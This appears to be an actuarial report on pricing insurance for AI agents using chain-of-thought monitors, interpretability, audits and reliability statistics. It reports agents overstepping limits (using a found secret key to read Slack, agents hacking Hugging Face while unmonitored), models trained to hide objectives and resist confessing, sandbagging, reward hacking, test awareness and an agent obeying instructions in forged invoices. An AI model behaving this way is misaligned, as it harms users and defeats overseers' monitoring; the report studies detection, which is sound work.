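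Faithfulness still matters, because a monitor can't find what the text leaves out. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, and checked whether the answer and the reasoning reflected it. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool, as an email or browsing history might reach an agent. In every model, the reasoning recorded a decision to follow the preference less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Two monitors also did worse where models more often followed a preference without recording it.

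The retailer's agent constantly reads order notes and customer histories through tools, so monitoring rates measured on cues in the customer's message could overstate how well monitoring works for this agent.

A monitor may also succeed without needing the model's written reasoning. In one case study from *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well. An insurer should therefore ask how much better a monitor performs with the reasoning than without it.

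### Before the policy starts

If a test for the bank's hidden flaw had METR's error rates, finding no flaw would lower the expected loss from $595,000 to about $104,000, nearly as low as a perfect examination would. But those rates apply to runs in which the model used a clue. If testing never triggers the flaw, even an excellent monitor can't detect reasoning that the agent hasn't produced.

Written reasoning could reveal more than an ordinary test if it exposes a mistaken rule before the rule causes a loss. For example, the bank's agent might process thousands of legitimate invoices correctly while writing that it treats any instruction in an invoice as coming from the bank. A reader could then predict that the agent would follow instructions in a forged invoice.

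Suppose a monitor finds such a rule in 40% of flawed agents during testing and wrongly reports one in 2% of sound agents.

| Result | Chance of a flaw | Expected annual loss | 99.5% TVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% | $595,000 | $100 million |
| Mistaken rule found | 51% | $5.18 million | $100 million |
| No mistaken rule found | 3.1% | $409,000 | $82 million |

In the earlier example of a flaw with a rare trigger, passing 60,000 ordinary test payments lowered the expected loss only to $592,000, so the written reasoning would add a good deal. That improvement depends entirely on the invented 40%, and the real rate is likely to vary with the kind of mistake. METR's results suggest that losses requiring several steps of planning will usually leave traces in the text. A misread digit in an account number may leave none, because the agent can copy a number without written reasoning.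 The range of losses that leave no trace may also be growing, since OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models when working without any reasoning.

### Counting near misses during the policy

Once the insurance is in force, the reasoning can reveal mistakes that caused no loss. The agent may misread the returns policy but approve a refund that was due anyway, or try to issue a forbidden refund that the retailer's software blocks. An actuary could count these near misses, as nuclear analysts count precursors to accidents.

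False alarms are the main obstacle. Suppose the agent misreads the policy in 500 of its million tasks a year, and 50 of those mistakes lead to claims. A monitor with METR's rates would catch about 497 of the 500, but it would also flag nearly 38,000 correct tasks, so only one flag in 77 would be genuine. Checking every flag, at two minutes each, would take almost 1,300 hours. Checking a random 5,000 would take about 170 hours and estimate the number of misreadings to within roughly 25%. For the retailer, this is hardly worth doing, because the 50 actual claims give the loss frequency with about the same precision.

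The bank has more to gain because it may go decades without a loss. Suppose that in a year of 1 million payments, a separate check stops three that the agent was about to send to the wrong people. The reasoning helps to confirm that these were real errors and not false stops. If the check lets through one error in 1,000 and each would cost $100 million, then:

expected loss = 3 × 1/1,000 × $100 million = $300,000 a year

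With only three events, the 95% interval runs from about $60,000 to $880,000. The assumption about the check matters even more. If the check is another copy of the same model and lets through one error in 20, the same three near misses imply an expected loss of about $16 million. The estimate depends mostly on whether the agent and the check fail together, as it does with a reactor's emergency pumps, and an actuary can learn little about that from the agent's reasoning.

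OpenAI has published something close to a near-miss count. It took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each redo the final step with simulated tools. A monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one case, Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

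| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 | 73 | 34 |
| Rate | 1 in 740 tasks | 1 in 1,600 tasks |
| Flags at level 4 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike most evidence about AI systems, this evidence includes both a count and an exposure. But the grades measure how strongly a user would object, not what the act would cost, and the models may behave differently in a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

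A fall in flags can also mean that the monitor is missing more. If, hypothetically, it caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 81 and 57, a drop of 30% rather than 53%. Serious acts are often obvious from the actions alone, and Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's. Still, an insurer can't convert flags into a frequency without knowing what share of serious misbehaviour the monitor catches for each model.

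### Reconstructing the cause of a claim

After a claim, the insurer wants to know what went wrong, to decide whether the policy covers the loss and to estimate how often it will happen again. The agent's reasoning for the sofa refund cites a defect. A claims handler can check whether the customer's message describes one, as they would check a statement from an employee. If the message doesn't, the reasoning contains a factual error, but that error may not have caused the refund.

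Rerunning the agent is a better test of cause. Deleting the sentence about the lawyer cut the chance of a refund from 90% to 30%. Assuming the sentence never prevents a refund, about 60 of every 90 refunds would not have happened without it, so the handler can put the chance that it caused the refund at about two in three. This works only if the supplier still has the same version of the model and the retailer has kept the agent's full input.

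The handler should use the reasoning the model wrote at the time, not an explanation requested later. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a line of reasoning that made a model leave something out of a list, then asked the model why the item was missing. They did this 30,000 times and, as the title indicates, found that the models tended not to give the real reason.

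The customer's message from the model is also a poor substitute for its written reasoning. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A retailer that keeps only its customer conversations may have discarded the most useful evidence.

Even complete records need a reader who can spot errors in them. Li and colleagues had three language models judge written analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The judges had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Across three sets of analyses, they identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. In one case, the reasoning attributed a memory error to a mechanism that can't occur, and all three judges accepted it. Two human reviewers rejected it, although the humans agreed with each other only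 moderately across all the cases. For a technical claim, an actuary should investigate a plausible written cause before accepting it.

### What happens when the model changes during the year?

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason more briefly, and its average monitorability score on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training recovered just over half of the drop.

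A supplier might make such a change halfway through a policy just to reduce its computing costs. Suppose there are 20 near misses in each half of the year, and the retailer's monitor catches 90% of them before the update and 50% afterwards. The confirmed count falls from 18 to 10, and an insurer that adjusts its price to the count would lower the premium even though the agent is no safer.

The insurer could guard against this by planting known mistakes. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 planted cases before the update and 25 of 50 afterwards, the actuary can correct the counts, or at least stop relying on them. A policy could require this test after every model update. The planted cases would have to resemble the mistakes that cause claims, which is easier to arrange for wrongful refunds than for a payment error that nobody has seen.

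### What developers disclose

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. It looks for five disclosures: outside access to the full reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, a measure of how readable the reasoning is, a set of faithfulness tests, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and how much reading the reasoning improves monitoring over watching actions alone. No company reports all five, but each item appears in at least one company's disclosures.

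All three companies compare monitors that can read a model's reasoning with monitors that can't, but they use different tasks and scoring methods, so an insurer can't rank their models from the published figures. No company reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. All three have also said that monitoring their recent models raises new difficulties. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though it found the reasoning still readable and informative.

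A good published score doesn't show that anyone is using the monitor. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in what Davies and Bearman call arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of the agents' reasoning would probably have caught them, but the monitoring wasn't running at the time. An insurer would need to know what share of the insured agent's tasks a monitor covers and who acts on its alarms.

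Some providers release only a summary of the reasoning, and Li and colleagues point out that a summary can remove the hesitation and self-correction that a monitor would use. A hit rate measured on the full text doesn't apply to the summary. Several developers have already given METR the full text under agreed terms, and Davies and Bearman recommend giving it to qualified outsiders such as embedded evaluators, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers. Their examples don't include insurers, so an underwriter might have to rely on one of these groups to measure the error rates.

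## Does knowledge of a model's internal circuits change the estimate?

A model computes its answer whether or not it writes any reasoning, so a record of the computation could reveal mistakes that don't appear in the text, and perhaps flaws that no test or customer has triggered yet. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, have built tools for making such records.

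### How researchers find a circuit

A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each word using units called neurons. Studying neurons one at a time rarely works, because most respond to several unrelated things. A neuron in the retailer's agent might respond to legal threats, Portuguese and sofas. Researchers think this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

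A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of features, which are patterns that often match something a person can name. Researchers train it to copy the activity closely while using few features at a time:

training loss = reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

A larger λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to interpret, but a less exact copy.

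A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. For that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a related network called a cross-layer transcoder. It predicts what the multilayer perceptrons will produce from what goes into them, so it can take their place. The researchers make this swap to get a replacement model built from features, then trace one answer back through it. The influence of one feature on another is:

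influence = activity of the first feature × strength of the connection

A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1 to the next feature. These contributions form an attribution graph, a diagram with arrows running from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the weak ones, which typically cuts the number of features tenfold and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

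### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

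The attribution graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A weaker shortcut ran directly from Dallas to Austin. Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on the real model. They had fixed the feature labels and groups before the test, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

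| Change inside the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

This is good evidence of what caused the model's output for one sentence. It does not include a failure rate, and the strengths on the arrows don't measure one. Nobody has counted how often the Texas features fail to activate when they should.

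Another circuit in the study bears more directly on claims, because it concerns invented facts. In Haiku, features meaning "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model says it doesn't know. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, although the model didn't know the answer. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. (Some of their other interventions did not work as expected, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.)

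An examiner could use this to look for a similar weakness in the retailer's agent, which might invent warranty terms for brands it recognises but has no information about. Suppose it does so in 5% of test questions about such brands, customers ask 20,000 of these questions a year, and one invented term in 20 costs the retailer $400. The expected loss rises by:

20,000 × 5% × 1/20 × $400 = $20,000 a year

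The examiner can use the circuit to decide which questions to ask. The circuit also suggests that the problem extends to every familiar brand, which an examiner who had seen only one invented warranty might not guess.

### How much the diagrams leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

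In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next word as the original in 50% of cases, excluding words that the original predicted easily. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the answer came from the words of the prompt. The other 39% came from error nodes, which represent activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce and that nobody can interpret. In a disguised request to write malware, error nodes covered almost all of the disguised words, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

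The method also leaves out how the model selects which parts of the text to attend to. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had linked the end of the war to 1945. A payment agent that copies an account number from an invoice probably relies heavily on attention. If it copied the wrong number, the graph might show only that this number was on the invoice.

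Better features might fill some of these gaps, but it is hard to know how many features are missing because nobody has a list of a real model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of those features.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that using their methods and finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe. Suppose examiners of the bank's payment agent can recognise the hidden flaw only when the method works, which is a quarter of the time, and never raise a false alarm. Finding no flaw then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which lowers the expected loss from $595,000 to $476,000 and the 99.5% TVaR from $100 million to $95 million.

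### From a mechanism to a guaranteed error rate

An actuary would get much more from a mathematical proof that a model's error rate does not exceed a stated limit. Testing can't prove this unless it covers every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) showed that understanding a model's mechanism lets someone prove such a limit with far less computation than testing every input.

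The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so they could test them all. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

The researchers then worked out how the models do it. Each increase of one in a number's value multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The model then copies whatever it attends to.

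A proof based on this explanation has two parts: a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument that no model with those weights can do worse. If the explanation doesn't cover a component, the program assumes that the component does as much damage as it can, so it has to allow for more damage when the explanation covers less.

One of their proofs relies on the network having only a few separate paths from input to output. If the model is right on certain simplified inputs, each containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from them, so the program has far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and replace parts of the model with simpler approximations.

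| Method of proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy | Errors allowed per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 800 |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.31% | 46,900 |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 298,000 |
| Approximate another component, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% | 999,997 |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than trying every input, but it allows 59 times as many errors as the models make. Among short proofs of similar length, the guarantees were better for models that fitted the explanation more closely. Short proofs are therefore an unusually objective test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because a poor explanation leads to a weak guarantee.

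A guarantee of this kind would cover inputs that nobody has tried, which is what the bank's insurer needs. But a limit of 46,900 errors per million would be useless for an agent that should misdirect fewer than one payment in 10 million. The insurer would also need a formal definition of a correct payment and a description of the payments the agent will receive. Even then, the proof would limit only the frequency of errors, not their severity.

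Larger models make the calculation much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 fragments, so nobody can try them all. The shortcuts also become less effective, because small approximation errors can add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of the model's matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Ameisen and colleagues found a related problem in the 18-layer model. When they altered a feature, the effects in the replacement model matched those in the real model fairly well one layer later, but less well over further layers.

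*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-up papers and treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, a more modest use than certifying a product. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. That might work for larger models, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

### Can auditors find a flaw that someone planted?

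In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The teams may not have needed the model's internals, since Marks later wrote that semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning, was a good alternative for studying the training data.

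AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to disclose it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

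With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best addition was a tool that doesn't look inside the model but gives it many openings of plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. This raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that use the model's internals raised the average rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

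An actuary can't calculate a likelihood ratio from these figures, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, which left no sound models on which to measure false alarms. An investigator that must make ten guesses will suggest ten problems even for a sound model. The next table therefore assumes that auditors wrongly flag 10% of sound agents, and applies the published detection rates to the bank's agent. A clear result means that the auditors found nothing.

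| Models and tools | Behaviour found | Expected loss if clear | 99.5% TVaR if clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, chat only | 35.5% | $460,000 | $92 million |
| All models, best tool without internals | 58.0% | $337,000 | $67 million |
| Easiest models, chat only | 40.2% | $435,000 | $87 million |
| Easiest models, tools using internals | 46.9% | $398,000 | $80 million |
| Hardest models, average of all tools | 22.2% | $531,000 | $100 million |

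Access to internals lowers the expected loss by about $37,000 a year for the easiest models. An audit of the hardest models barely changes the estimate, whichever tools the auditors use.

Part of the problem was the investigator, Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best current models. A sparse autoencoder found features for programming-contest problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator's questions about puzzles and code stayed generic. Another tool pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, but this often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, and the success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of the same evidence.

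### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

These detection rates matter to an insurer only if planted flaws resemble those that develop by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted flaws may be easier to find, because they added each one with brief, narrow training. Such training tends to change a small, recognisable part of the model, whereas an accidental flaw may be more spread out.

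Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the training can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. They examined published models trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. These models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original's. When Wang and colleagues used a less damaging method to train the same rules into models, one tool for reading internals improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

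They also planted biases about patients' gender, age or race in 163 versions of a medical question-answering model, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. All three internal tools helped an AI auditor find the racial bias, but one of them lowered the auditor's score on the age bias by 0.21 on a scale of 1 to 5. The racial bias was easier to detect from the internals of models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, while the gender bias was harder to detect from the internals of models that had kept more of their chat quality.

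An actuary can't reduce every published detection rate by a fixed amount, because a more realistic model may be easier or harder to audit. A rate is more credible if it holds across several ways of planting a flaw in the model. In AuditBench, the average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on the training method alone.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

A probe is a much simpler way to use a model's internals. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as a harmful request, and fit a formula that uses the model's internal activity to separate the two groups. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activity of the model's units. A probe doesn't explain how the model works, but it can check every task with little computation.

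In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes were better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features at detecting harmful requests disguised by tricks that weren't in the training data. The linear probes also performed very well given how little compute they needed. The researchers had expected the sparse autoencoder features to help, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

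The features helped the team find misleading patterns in its own data, though the team thinks it could have found them another way. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods matched sparse autoencoders on similar tasks. Smith and colleagues responded by giving basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Marks objected that even a perfect set of features might not make a better classifier, so the experiment was a poor test of whether the features were right. The objection is scientifically fair, but an insurer that wants to detect forged payment instructions should still buy whichever detector works better.

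By December 2025, the DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). It now picks practical safety problems and measures whether its methods help solve them.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change by Anthropic's team. For years the team's main aim was to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. That has proved difficult, and the need for partial answers has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it writes may catch less. Anthropic also has to investigate real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers, and the findings often depend on what the model was computing when it acted.

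The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. An insurer would need the same two error rates for these monitors as for monitors of written reasoning.

### Can only internals reveal a flaw that nobody has triggered?

If the bank's agent has a flaw that only one payment in 10 million triggers, a test of 60,000 ordinary payments will hardly ever set it off. But the flaw must still be somewhere in the weights, which is the best argument for examining them.

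Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that inspecting a model's internals can reveal a problem without anyone seeing the model misbehave. They studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers. Features representing those errors were active in every conversation with a user, even where the errors were irrelevant, and an examiner who knew what the features meant could have noticed them.

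Many flaws may be harder to see. An attribution graph normally shows only the features active on one prompt, so it would miss a mechanism that stays inactive until its trigger arrives. Ameisen and colleagues can also examine connections that hold across all prompts, but these are often harder to interpret. Even an expert usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph. At that rate, studying 1,000 payments would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours and would still almost certainly miss a trigger this rare.

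Methods that don't use internals can also sometimes find a trigger. One AuditBench behaviour was giving purely positive feedback, but only to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and none of the internal tools helped. The investigator then had the model write messages as if it were the user, and the model kept inventing users from Anthropic. Using this method, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which auditors without access to internals could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

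Methods that don't examine a model's internals can therefore also reveal an untriggered flaw. But an internal examination doesn't have to be very good to be better than ordinary testing for a flaw this rare. If it caught a quarter of such flaws and raised no false alarms, finding nothing would lower the expected loss to $476,000, compared with $592,000 after the 60,000 test payments. No benchmark has yet measured how often internal examinations catch such flaws in payment agents, and AuditBench's results suggest that the insurer should also price a direct search for triggers before paying for a circuit diagram.

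If the supplier replaces the model during the policy, the examiners may also have to train a new cross-layer transcoder, which takes considerable computing time and effort.

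## How much does a record of safe operation say about rare, large losses?

An insurer can count how often an agent fails without knowing how the agent works. For ordinary losses, this works well. The retailer's 50 claims in a year, for example, give the claim frequency to within about 30%. The bank's payment agent has never sent $100 million to the wrong people, so its actuary has to work out how much can be inferred from a count of zero.

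### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n tasks without a failure, and each task independently has the same probability p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After 100,000 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. A business that runs 10 million tasks a year could therefore have about 300 failures a year, which would cost $1.2 million at $4,000 each.

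This bound is not a best estimate, since the agent may never fail at all. To get an expected loss, the actuary has to add a view about which failure rates were plausible before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work through the case of an observer who starts with no such view. After a clean period of length t₀, this observer's probability of a further clean period of length t is:

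t₀ / (t₀ + t)

To this observer, a system that has run for any length of time without failing has a 50% chance of running that long again. After five clean years, the observer would give the bank's agent a one-in-six chance of causing the loss in the sixth year, for an expected loss of nearly $17 million. It would take 167 clean years to bring the expected loss down to the $595,000 that the bank's actuary started with. The actuary's figure was so much lower because it relied on existing beliefs about flawed and sound agents, which no realistic record could have supplied.

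### How much testing would be enough?

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock did this kind of calculation for driverless cars, using 2013 US rates of road deaths, injuries and crashes.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
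| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Both columns of miles use 95% confidence, and the last column also allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need a month to cover 1.6 million miles, 12.5 years to cover 275 million and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Road tests can therefore establish the frequency of small losses long before they provide much evidence about deaths.

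Aircraft software has to meet even stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, one copy would run in testing for more than a million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies tested at once would run for 114 years before the first failure.

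Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

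Testers also cannot make up for this by putting the software under extra strain. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 40 tonnes can be fairly confident that it will hold 20, but software failures usually come from particular combinations of events, so passing a harder test does not guarantee passing an easier one. Even a long record of safe operation does not rule out a large failure. Bell's US telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

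Butler and Finelli found an exception that matters for AI agents. A system that receives one input a day, but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, could be shown to meet the aircraft target after 1.3 years of testing. The bank's agent is closer to this case than a flight computer is, because the bank can run many copies at once. If a test payment costs 2 cents, the bank could run 30 million for $600,000. A flawed agent that fails once in 10 million payments would have a 5% chance of passing them all. A pass would lower the expected loss from $595,000 to about $125,000.

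That reduction depends on the actuary's belief that agents are either sound or flawed at about this rate. Without that belief, the actuary could conclude from 30 million clean payments only that the yearly chance of a loss is at most about 10%. To lower this bound to 0.1% through testing alone, the bank would need 3 billion clean payments, which would cost $60 million.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests. They noted that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is right. If there is a 10% chance that the bank's simulated payments can't set off the flaw, the expected loss after 30 million clean tests is about $175,000, and more tests won't remove that doubt. How much reliability anyone can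 demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget, and Littlewood and Strigini rejected the idea that their work had set one numerical limit for all software.

### Adding a reason to expect no fault

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a clean record with other evidence without requiring a full set of prior beliefs. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, considers every full set consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the worst prediction.

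Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply this to a system that may be entirely free of the relevant fault. Let P be the probability of that before testing. If the fault is present, each trial fails with an unknown probability q. After n clean trials, the chance of n more is:

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)²ⁿ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The denominator is the probability of n trials without a failure, and the numerator is the probability of 2n trials without one. A fault with a tiny q will rarely cause a failure, and n clean trials nearly rule out a fault with a large q. The worst value of q is in between, where a faulty system could easily pass the first n trials and then fail in the next n. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading the belief over several values of q can't give a worse prediction than putting it all on the worst one.

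To find that value, write x for (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty system passes the first n trials. Then:

R = [P + (1 − P)x²] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = √P / (1 + √P), and putting this back into the formula gives:

worst-case R = 2√P / (1 + √P)

The chance of surviving as many trials again is at least 83% if P is 50%, and at least 97% if P is 90%. The next table also gives the worst case for shorter and longer periods.

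| Prior chance of no fault | Survives a further tenth of the period | Survives as long again | Survives ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 48% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97% | 93% |

The last column shows why the prior matters so much for rare losses. As the forecast extends further beyond the record, the record counts for less and the worst case falls towards P. It never falls below P, because a system without the fault survives for any length of time.

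A prior that looks cautious can give much more optimistic results. Suppose P is 50% and, if there is a fault, every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A faulty system would then fail half of its trials on average. But 1,000 clean trials rule out nearly all of the high rates, so the chance of another 1,000 clean trials is 99.95% instead of 83%. An actuary who can justify more detailed beliefs than a single P may use them. As those beliefs become more complete, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

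*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to driverless cars because calculations based on miles alone ignore everything known before the road test. The follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), found that even limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims. One of the researchers on this problem later cautioned, in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims are still hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

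### Where an explanation enters the calculation

An explanation can change P, the chance that the agent has no hidden flaw, even though it adds no trials to the record. The bank's actuary starts with P at 95%. After one clean year, the worst-case chance that a flaw causes a loss in the next year is 1.28%. If the examiners described earlier, who clear 90% of sound agents and 20% of flawed ones, clear this agent, P rises to 98.8% and the worst case falls to 0.29%. A search of the agent's circuits with a likelihood ratio of 0.75 would raise P only to 96.2% and lower the worst case to 0.97%.

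These percentages are worst-case figures, not estimates of the expected loss. A 1.28% chance of losing $100 million comes to $1.28 million, more than the $500,000 that the flaw contributed to the original estimate. The original estimate assumed that a flawed agent causes the loss in 10% of years, while the worst case assumes 51%. An actuary could use the conservative figure to test how much a price depends on that 10%, but would overcharge the bank by using it as the mean. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that deliberate pessimism can make a prediction useless.

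The prior needs evidence of its own, and a developer's good reputation does not supply much. Suppose a development method has produced n products, all free of the relevant fault. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who began with no view of the method should give the next product this chance of being fault-free:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Eight successes out of eight justify a prior of 90%. The formula also gives 50% to a developer with no products, but only because it assumes ignorance, so even 50% isn't a safe default. The eight successes are uncertain too, since an older product may contain a fault that nobody has triggered. The new product may also differ from the old ones in a way that matters.

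An explanation with known error rates could replace some of this history. To raise P from 50% to 90%, a clear result would need a likelihood ratio of 0.11. A clear result from the best AuditBench tool has a ratio of 0.47, assuming the same 10% false-alarm rate as earlier, and would raise P to 68%. Mathematical proofs could do better, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

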